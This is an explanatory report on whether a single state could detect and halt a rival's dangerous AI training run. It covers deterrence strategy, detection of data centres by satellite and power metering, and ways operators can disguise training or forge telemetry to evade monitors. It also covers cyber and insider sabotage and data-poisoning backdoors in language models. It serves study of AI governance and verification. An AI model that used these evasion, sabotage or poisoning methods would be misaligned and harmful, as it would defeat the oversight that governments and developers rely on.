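# Can one actor alone stop a rival's dangerous AI training run?

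## What would it mean for one actor to stop a rival's training run?

A training run is the computation, usually lasting weeks or months, that produces or improves an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The largest runs need data centres that draw as much electricity as a big city, and only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can afford them. Some researchers and strategists fear that such a run will produce a system that its makers cannot control or that gives its owner a decisive advantage over every other state. If a government has either fear and the developer refuses to stop, it may ask whether it could stop the run itself, by sabotage or by force.

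The best-known early proposal of this kind assumed an international agreement. In an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a cap on the computing power anyone may use, and a record of every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some readers took this as a call for nuclear first strikes. Two days later, he replied that he meant an alliance that would announce its intention beforehand, attack with conventional weapons and accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. He acknowledged that most treaties bind only their signatories and that such an alliance would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, Iraq's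 unfinished nuclear reactor, as a precedent, but it is a poor fit for his proposal because Israel acted alone.

From 2025, strategists turned to states acting on their own behalf. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which rival states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. States would make these threats to protect themselves, because a rival's very powerful AI would endanger everyone else even if the rival kept control of it, and would endanger the rival too if it lost control. An alliance enforcing a treaty can pool its intelligence, cut off supplies and spread any retaliation among its members, but a state acting alone has to find the project, disable it with its own means and face the consequences of the attack.

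### The parts of a training run

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training software feeds the model a batch of data, measures its error, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. The final weights are the finished model, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. During training, the software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume. Developers keep checkpoints because hardware in large clusters fails routinely, but they are just as useful after sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay on deterrence, points out that developers can go back to the last good version even when they notice the damage late.

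"Compute" means the chips available to a project and the calculations those chips can do. The length of a run follows from a simple division:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak actually achieved)

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 500 trillion trillion operations on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the customary unit of comparison. If each chip can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and the run achieves 30 per cent of that, the run takes a little over six months. A developer that loses half its chips midway, but nothing else, needs twice as long to finish the rest. Better algorithms shorten a run by reducing the number of operations it needs. Researchers therefore use the term effective compute, which means physical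 compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A method that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute without any new chips.

The chips sit close together so that they can exchange results quickly, which concentrates the heat they produce. One standard Nvidia rack, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 processors and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and carries it to water, and large chillers or cooling towers release the heat outside. Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site gas turbines or both. Diesel generators provide backup; the plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238. Fast network links join the racks into one machine, and storage systems hold the training data and checkpoints.

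A project also needs data, including text, computer code and, increasingly, material generated by other models. It needs researchers to design the run, engineers to keep it going and construction crews to expand the site around it. According to Epoch AI, about 3,000 workers were at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. The researchers may work in another city, and copies of the code, data and checkpoints may be there too. In that case, bombing the data centre would destroy the machines but leave the project's knowledge intact.

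Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site of Anthropic and Amazon first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone. Colossus 2, which SpaceX owns, follows at 946 megawatts and Abilene at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimated the data center figures largely from satellite images and permits, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

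The Chinese site that Epoch AI has studied most closely, a campus in Inner Mongolia, is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists it at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which is 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, of a larger site of roughly one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

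### Why ending one job need not end the project

Developers used to do most of a model's training in one long stage called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens the behavior that scores well. This later stage has grown into a large computation of its own, and a company can run it on one model while it pretrains the next. Further gains come from the tools and instructions that developers build around a finished model. MIRI's essay stresses that abilities can advance considerably after pretraining, in ways that developers do not fully foresee. An attacker who waits for one big run to begin may therefore miss the work that produces the dangerous abilities.

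Companies treat these activities as separable. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. That pause covered one kind of training on some models, and an attacker who forced the same pause from outside would have stopped no more than that.

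Finished models also help develop their successors by writing code and running experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this assistance from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research without humans. They give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. Such a recursion could consist of many copies of an existing model and a stream of smaller experiments rather than one giant training run, and it could restart wherever someone had the weights and enough chips.

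Spending figures also suggest that a company could repeat a ruined training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese firms, over periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample, the error margins are wide, and spending is an imperfect measure because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Still, OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million out of $5 billion. If an attacker ruined only the output of those runs, the company could afford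 to repeat them and would already know what worked. Destroying the chips would disrupt its experiments as well.

Projects and sites also do not match one to one. A large data centre may run many jobs for several customers. SpaceX, for instance, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A strike on such a building could cripple another customer's work while the intended target carried on elsewhere. The 86 sites that Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026 held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the rest was in places the survey did not cover.

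### Halt, delay and deter

Much disagreement about whether sabotage "works" arises because people use that word for three different results. Sabotage can halt a project, ending it against its owner's will so that it does not resume under another name or at another site. It can delay the project, so that it finishes later. Or fear of the response can deter the owner from proceeding, in which case the attack need never happen.

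Most of the ways to attack a computation only delay it. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both projects, but espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes had not ended development in any of the games observed. The games are weak evidence about real data centres because they show what players and referees find plausible, and the essay acknowledges that the sample is limited.

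The value of a delay depends on how people use the time. Six months may be very valuable if safety researchers are close to a solution or diplomats are close to an agreement. If nobody uses the time, the same danger arrives six months later, and the rival is more hostile. The rival could also rebuild on a larger scale than before, if it can still buy chips and computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

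MIRI's essay follows the usual division of deterrence into denial and punishment. Denial means persuading a rival that its training run would fail, for example by threatening to wreck it. Punishment means persuading the rival that even a successful run would leave it worse off, for example by threatening its power grid, trade or military targets. A state that can only delay a project can do little to deter by denial, so it has to rely on punishment to deter a determined rival.

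Acting alone means acting without a treaty, a coalition, or help from the target or its suppliers. That rules out inspectors the rival has agreed to admit, joint export controls, and off-switches both sides have installed. A state can still do whatever it can decide on by itself, including spying, hacking, bombing, bribing an employee of the project, or forbidding its own companies to sell to the rival. Bribing an employee does not count as getting help from the target, because the target's leaders have not agreed to anything. If the state needs another government to forbid sales as well, it is no longer acting alone.

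### Five conditions

To halt a project in this way, an actor has to satisfy five conditions.

1. It must notice the danger in time, which means telling a dangerous project from the many ordinary uses of similar buildings before the finished weights exist and someone has copied them.
2. It must reach the project, through its networks, its staff, its supplies or its walls.
3. It must do enough damage. A failed cooling system at one site may cost the owner days, while the loss of most of its chips could cost far more.
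4. It must keep the project from recovering with checkpoints, spare capacity and people who remember how they did it the first time.
5. It must bear the response, from retaliation in kind up to war, and be willing to do so before it knows whether the attack has succeeded.

Because all five conditions must hold at once, moderately good odds on each give poor odds overall. An actor with a hypothetical 80% chance of success at each step, given success at the earlier steps, would succeed overall about one time in three. Delaying the run doesn't require the fourth condition, because the project may recover as long as it does so late. Deterrence requires the rival to believe that the threat would hurt enough and that the attacker would carry it out, whether or not either belief is true.

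Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. If the attacker strikes early, there are fewer finished weights to track down, but the evidence of danger is thin and the owner has time to rebuild. Waiting gives the attacker better evidence but increases the risk that copies of the model are already stored elsewhere. Heavier damage slows recovery but gives the victim more reason to retaliate. Repeated attacks might stop a project permanently, but each one exposes the attacker to retaliation.

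## Can an outsider tell in time that a dangerous run is under way?

To stop a rival's training run, a state must first learn that a large computing site exists, that the site is training a model and not just serving customers, and that the model will be dangerous. Satellites often reveal a large site, but they show little of what its chips are computing and nothing of what the finished model will be able to do.

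### Finding the site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the features to look for in satellite images are cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and even low-resolution images show land clearing and new buildings. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A watcher may therefore have many months' notice of new capacity.

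Smaller sites are harder to spot, mainly because their cooling looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out in *How to Catch a GPU* what a site of each size looks like from above when nobody tries to hide it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Steady power | Visible cooling | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mostly |
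| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | with difficulty |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | no |

A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers look out of place on a building that small, though they are common on very large commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt threshold is based on one open-source experiment, and intelligence agencies may do better. In that experiment, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the few below.

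Grok 4's training run used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a rival would find it difficult to hide a site of that size, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a data center could be hidden on the seabed. Submarine cables could carry the 150 to 200 megawatts that 100,000 H100s might need, and seawater would cool the chips. The main obstacle is repairs, because technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Construction would also attract attention, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. A state would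 more plausibly build underground or disguise the site as a factory. Geophysical sensors can help find underground construction (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025), although a careful builder can suppress some of the signals.

Electricity use is an unreliable clue, because smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has counted also draw a large, flat load day and night, as data centres do. A foreign state would also need the utility's records. Satellites can detect heat without anyone's permission. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows which cooling systems and substations are active at a large bitcoin mine in Texas. Heat alone would not have distinguished the mine from an AI developer's data centre.

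Chip sales put a rough upper limit on the computing power a rival can hide. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. That is still about ten times as many as Grok 4's run needed, if the chips are comparable. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they use remotely. It suggests that Chinese firms prefer such sites to American clouds because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. An analyst who counted only data centres in China would miss these runs.

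People with inside knowledge can fill some of these gaps. Industry estimates of the number of Amazon's data centres ranged from 100 to 475 until leaked figures showed that the company had used 924 in 2023, according to SourceMaterial's *Amazon's hidden data centres*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists researchers, operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors among those who could reveal an undeclared site. Spending can also be traced. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that an illicit project to match Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model from 2024, would cost roughly $441 million under the restrictions of one proposed treaty. A government with legal authority over the suspects can interview them and audit their accounts, but a foreign state acting alone has to recruit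 informants in secret.

### Telling training from serving customers

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the Nebraska site's computing equipment at 237 megawatts, equivalent to 199,000 H100s, and the site's cost at $9 billion. It lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much.

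An observer with a meter on the power supply can learn more, because a large training run's power use rises and falls about once a second. The chips compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's electricity use and searched for this cycle with a method from sonar that can follow a tone as its pitch changes. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

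An operator can disguise the pulse by varying the amount of work in each cycle. With the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found, the detector missed up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day it still caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In a small trial, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the electricity data came from a model, and the part that represents serving customers has not been checked against real measurements. Some harmless workloads also have a similar pulse. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could hide the pulse completely, and data centres may install it anyway to protect the grid.

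In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used measurements from a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip to tell training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The most successful disguise mixed small updates to the model with ordinary use. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it in 48 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and in at least 98 per cent after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update.

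Even good measurements leave room to hide some work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reports that each hidden operation uses 0.53 trillionths of a joule in an 8-bit number format and 0.77 in a 16-bit one. The same amount of unexplained electricity could therefore power about 45 per cent more operations in the 8-bit format. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking a chip's current against the work its operator has declared.

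Most of this research is meant for a treaty under which inspectors install the meters and operators declare what they run. A state acting alone would have to smuggle a sensor into the site or steal readings from the operator's systems. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, explore using sensors built into the chips, but software under the operator's control reads those sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that this software could forge the results. An agent with enough access to install a trustworthy meter could probably learn more by talking to the staff.

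The distinction between training and serving is also becoming less useful. Reinforcement learning spends much of its compute on letting a model attempt tasks, which is the same operation as answering customers. An observer who does not find the steady pulse of training therefore cannot conclude that the model has stopped improving.

### Judging what the model will be able to do

Evidence of danger lies in test results, research notes and staff conversations, so an outsider needs a human source or access to the developer's network to obtain it. American developers may be easy targets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of their security, concluded that foreign powers had probably already penetrated the leading labs. Researchers told the investigators that security had improved somewhat but was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks", according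 to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), expects Chinese labs to be harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the state, although many publish their models.

Even with complete access, an outsider would still have to forecast the finished model's abilities. MIRI's essay on deterrence observes that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A stolen test report describes only the checkpoint tested, and the finished model may be much more capable. Stolen documents may also be false. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap and disinformation widespread, so human sources will matter more.

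### Missed projects and false alarms

Arnold argues that these difficulties undermine MAIM, the standoff in which rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage. A state might miss a real bid for superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every field) because its spies failed to notice a new model design. It might also attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips to set up a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and prepares to sabotage it.

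He thinks governments are likely to watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can put a developer ahead without them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than its American competitors, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in spurts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and it may come from many labs at once.

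Spying can make matters worse, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its technology too. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described cyber operations as one of several tools that China uses to acquire American technology. An American company that finds Chinese intruders in its network therefore has little reason to believe that they were only checking whether its model was safe.

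False alarms are a particular problem when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a rival has 100 large AI projects, two of them dangerous, and an intelligence agency correctly flags a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one only 5 per cent of the time. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous projects and 4.9 harmless ones. Only about 27 per cent of its alarms will be correct, so nearly three out of four attacks based on them would hit a harmless project. These numbers are invented, but the agency's accuracy would be good by the standards of the evidence above.

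Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states into premature attacks. They reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which would reduce it through inspections, talks about limits and gradual escalation. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it does little to help a state that has to act without the rival's cooperation. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that such a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay argues that this is circular, because the state would be threatening to punish a violation it could not detect until the rival had admitted the inspectors. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten things it can see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, and the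 rival might well treat that as blackmail.

### Drawing a line that an outsider can see

According to MIRI's essay, a workable red line requires a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and at which stopping the project would still prevent the dangerous system. The rival must also know where the line is and have no way to build that system without crossing it.

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without humans. MIRI's essay objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A company might legitimately use AI systems that write software on their own, and turning them into a decisive weapon might then take very little time. An outsider would have to notice the change and respond in that time.

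Progress towards a recursion is also gradual. AI tools might speed up research by a tenth, later by a third, and later still double its pace, without ever giving a government an obvious reason to go to war. Strategists call advancing in such small steps salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, around any model capable of automating AI research, would prohibit a large share of ordinary development, because a model that is better at programming in general is usually better at AI research too.

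A compute limit seems more precise, but experts disagree widely about where to set it. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. Grok 4's run, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would have exceeded two of the four. Any limit also becomes outdated as better algorithms produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and the sites capable of a dangerous run then become smaller and harder to find.

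MIRI's essay argues for drawing the line much earlier, when advanced chips are produced or concentrated in data centres. Outsiders can observe both, and interference at that stage could still prevent the dangerous system from being built. But the state would be threatening facilities that also serve hospitals, banks and scientists, years before it could show that anyone had done something dangerous.

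Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also restrain people despite relying on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which has many competing definitions) would be useless, but they expect talks and limited early sabotage to make a rough line clearer.

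Ambiguity can make a rival more cautious, since it does not know how far it can safely go. But the power grid is an imperfect comparison, because everyone notices a blackout, while a lab can pass a milestone without outsiders knowing. A rival that expects to go undetected has little reason to fear any threat, vague or precise. A government considering an attack can keep its threshold secret, but it still needs to set one and have enough evidence to tell when the rival has reached it.

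### Attacking early or waiting

The earliest warnings are the least specific. Outsiders may spot a future data centre more than a year ahead, when its site is cleared, but even its owner may not know then which models it will train. Good evidence of danger may not exist until staff have tested a nearly finished model. By then the developer has saved checkpoints of it, and can copy the final weights to another site as soon as training ends, without announcing that they exist.

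A simple calculation shows how narrow the opportunity can be. Let *p* be the probability that the project is dangerous and *s* the probability that an attack would still prevent the danger. An attack is worth its cost only if

*p* × *s* > cost of the attack ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose that before training begins *p* is 0.27, as in the earlier example, and *s* is 0.9, so their product is about 0.24. Halfway through the run, both might be 0.6, which gives 0.36. Once testing has made the danger almost certain, *p* might be 0.95, but *s* might have fallen to 0.2 because copies are already in several places, which gives 0.19. If the attack would do 30 per cent as much harm as it would prevent, the state should attack in the middle of the run but not at the other two times. If it would do 40 per cent as much, the state should not attack at any of the three.

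A government that fears for its survival will put very different numbers into the formula. If the harm is permanent domination by a rival, almost any consequence of attacking looks small by comparison, so even weak evidence is enough to justify an attack under the formula. Arnold describes how this could escalate, because each side expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough and so has a reason to attack first. In the earlier example, false alarms about cloud services would then start wars.

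The time available to stop a dangerous run depends on how quickly AI could improve itself. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days and leave no time for a considered response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have recursive self-improvement taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which they regard as plenty of time to disrupt it. Nobody has yet observed this process, however, and a foreign agency may not notice when it begins. If the agency needs two months to notice it and another to confirm it, and its government takes a month to decide, a process that lasts four months will be over by the time the government decides to act.

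## Could cyber operations or insiders stop a run?

A government that has decided to act will probably consider hackers and recruited employees before bombers, because it can deny having sent the hackers or recruited the employees. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM's proponents also keep missiles as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks.

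An intruder could interrupt the run. An intruder could also corrupt the computation without anyone noticing, so that the run finishes on time but produces a worse model, or leave the owner unable to trust the model, whether or not anything is wrong with it. The advocacy group ARI (2026) considers it worse for an AI service to seem to work while malicious code spreads through it than to go offline. Hidden corruption is also worse than an interruption for a training run, mainly because the owner can restart an interrupted run from a saved checkpoint.

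### Crashing the run

A crash destroys only the work done since the last checkpoint. If it can come at any moment, that is half the interval between checkpoints on average, so

average delay = half the checkpoint interval + time to restart

With hourly checkpoints and a one-hour restart, each crash loses about 1.5 hours. To delay a 100-day run by 10 days, or 240 hours, an attacker would have to crash it 160 times, about once every 16.5 hours until the run finished.

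Developers already cope with crashes on this scale. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives figures for two early runs, from a time when engineers often restarted failed jobs by hand. BLOOM, trained on 384 chips, had one or two chip failures a week, and Meta's OPT, trained on 992 chips, stopped more than 40 times in two weeks. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions and 47 stops for planned maintenance in 54 days, but still spent over 90 per cent of the time on useful training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

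More recent clusters fail far more often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a job on about 100,000 chips at Meta fails every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. An attacker's 160 crashes would add two days' worth of ordinary failures. When every chip had to wait for the repair, each failure stopped the whole job for up to 10 minutes, which left only 44 per cent of the time for training. To reduce this loss, Meta divided the chips into groups, each working on its own share of the data, so that when a chip fails, its group drops out and the others carry on. This cut the stoppage to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80 per cent. On such a system, the stoppages from 160 extra crashes would total about eight hours.

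These figures describe failures of single machines, which a developer can replace with spares. An attacker might instead target systems that the whole site shares, such as its storage or cooling controls. Cooling caused two of the nearly 700 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list for a job on 32,000 chips, so routine failures provide little evidence about recovery from the loss of a whole cooling plant. A cyberattack that broke physical equipment could keep a site idle for much longer than one that crashed its software.

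An attacker who uses only software has to keep the same access through many crashes while the owner looks for the cause. Owners have good tools for this search. Meta's engineers tested their tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the responsible server in 97.8 per cent of cases. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company's system detects common faults within about a minute, whereas standard software waits about ten. These tools are designed to find broken machines, so they may wrongly identify a healthy server as the cause of an intruder's crashes. But if the crashes continue after engineers replace that server, they have reason to suspect another cause.

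Suppose each crash carries a 5 per cent chance that the owner finds and closes the attacker's way in. The attacker would then cause 20 crashes on average, delaying the run by 30 hours, and would have about one chance in 3,700 of completing all 160.

Slowing the run could cause the same delay without crashes. A cluster working at 91 per cent of its normal speed would take about 110 days to do 100 days' work. The Llama 3 engineers found that machines that are slow but still working can be hard to spot. But they also noticed their cluster running 1 to 2 per cent slower in the midday heat, so they would probably have investigated a lasting drop of 9 per cent.

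### Corrupting the run unnoticed

If the intruder alters the computation and nobody notices, the software saves checkpoints of a damaged model. Restarting from the latest one no longer helps. The owner has to go back to the last checkpoint it can still trust, so

delay = training time since the last trusted checkpoint + time to find and remove the cause

If corruption begins on day 20 and the developer discovers it on day 80, the developer loses 60 days of work plus the time the investigation takes. One act of sabotage that stays hidden for 10 days is enough to delay a run by 10 days, while causing the same delay with crashes would take 160 of them.

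Accidental errors give some idea of how hard such damage is to trace. Chips occasionally produce wrong results without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of the interruptions on 32,000 chips to this or to other numerical errors. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly grown by more than ten million. Over three months, a ByteDance system running on 9,600 chips recorded 38,236 failures that produced an error message and 5,948 that did not. It detected the latter by monitoring for sudden jumps in the model's error and in the size of its updates. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that the fault is already affecting the training by the time such a jump appears. Even so, ByteDance's job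 did useful work 97 per cent of the time.

A saboteur would try to damage the model gradually, and hidden sabotage of industrial equipment has worked before, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. But developers test checkpoints during training, and a model that has stopped improving will do badly on those tests. If weekly tests reliably revealed the damage, the owner would lose about a week of training, plus the time spent investigating. Damage large enough to make a dangerous model harmless should show up in the scores unless it affects an ability that nobody tests, and careful developers are likely to test the abilities that outsiders fear most.

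Old checkpoints limit the damage, provided the developer keeps them where the intruder cannot alter them. The open project described in *LLM360 K2* (2025) saved 360 checkpoints over a single run, so engineers lose little work when hardware fails and have many earlier versions to fall back on. Salpekar and colleagues describe a check in which engineers run the same training steps on the same data several times and compare the checkpoints, which should match exactly. If a machine's results differ, it is faulty or someone has tampered with it.

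If all else fails, the developer can train the model again. A developer that spends as much as OpenAI could probably afford to, but if it discovers on day 95 that it has to start over, it has lost about three months, which could matter a great deal in a close race. If it never finds the sabotage, it may wrongly blame its own design for the poor result and base changes to its next model on that mistake. This is probably the best outcome for a saboteur, though it would be difficult for the saboteur to confirm.

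### Poisoned training data

An attacker may not need to enter the developer's network, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Planting material to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text.

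Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, with the largest such experiments to that point. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated each combination three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents gave the model a backdoor, a hidden reaction that made it produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and left its behavior otherwise normal.

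With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training data. In smaller experiments with other backdoors, including one that made a model switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

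The result matters to anyone who relies on a model to behave well, but the experiment offers little support for the idea that poisoning could stop a project. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* concludes from the result that poisoning is a low-cost way to sabotage a rival, and the cost may well be low. The article describes a study of AI rivalry by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, who list poisoning as a possible method but leave it out of their current model of the rivalry.

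The poisoned models still performed well. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden, and so wants the model to keep its abilities whenever the phrase is absent. A rival's dangerous system poisoned this way would keep doing research, writing software or planning operations until someone entered the phrase, which an outsider may be unable to do if the system runs inside a closed laboratory. The experiment did not measure how many poisoned documents it would take to make a model worse at everything.

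Souly and colleagues also trained only small models. The 2-trillion-weight model in Meta's failure records was about 150 times as large as their largest, and nobody can be sure that the pattern holds at that size. Later training may also weaken or remove the backdoor. When the researchers gave the models that switched to German further training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Current models go through long later stages of training on tasks and on text written by other models, where an outsider has fewer opportunities to plant documents.

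### Employees and suppliers

An employee has legitimate access and knows which faults colleagues will dismiss as routine. The one well-documented accusation that an insider sabotaged AI training dates from 2024 and involves no foreign government. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern that August and confirmed in October that he had "maliciously interfered" with its model training. The company sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It claimed he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it shared out resources, according to TechNode (2024).

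According to rumours on Chinese social media, the incident affected more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated and said that the damage was confined to one research project and did not affect its official ones. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the intern repeatedly denied any wrongdoing. ByteDance had good reason to play down the damage, so the true loss may have been greater. If the accusation is correct, one junior person with a grudge interfered with a project over two months, and a trained agent in a senior post might do much more damage. But the case gives no sign that ByteDance's model development stopped, and an agent would eventually have to explain the repeated failures around them.

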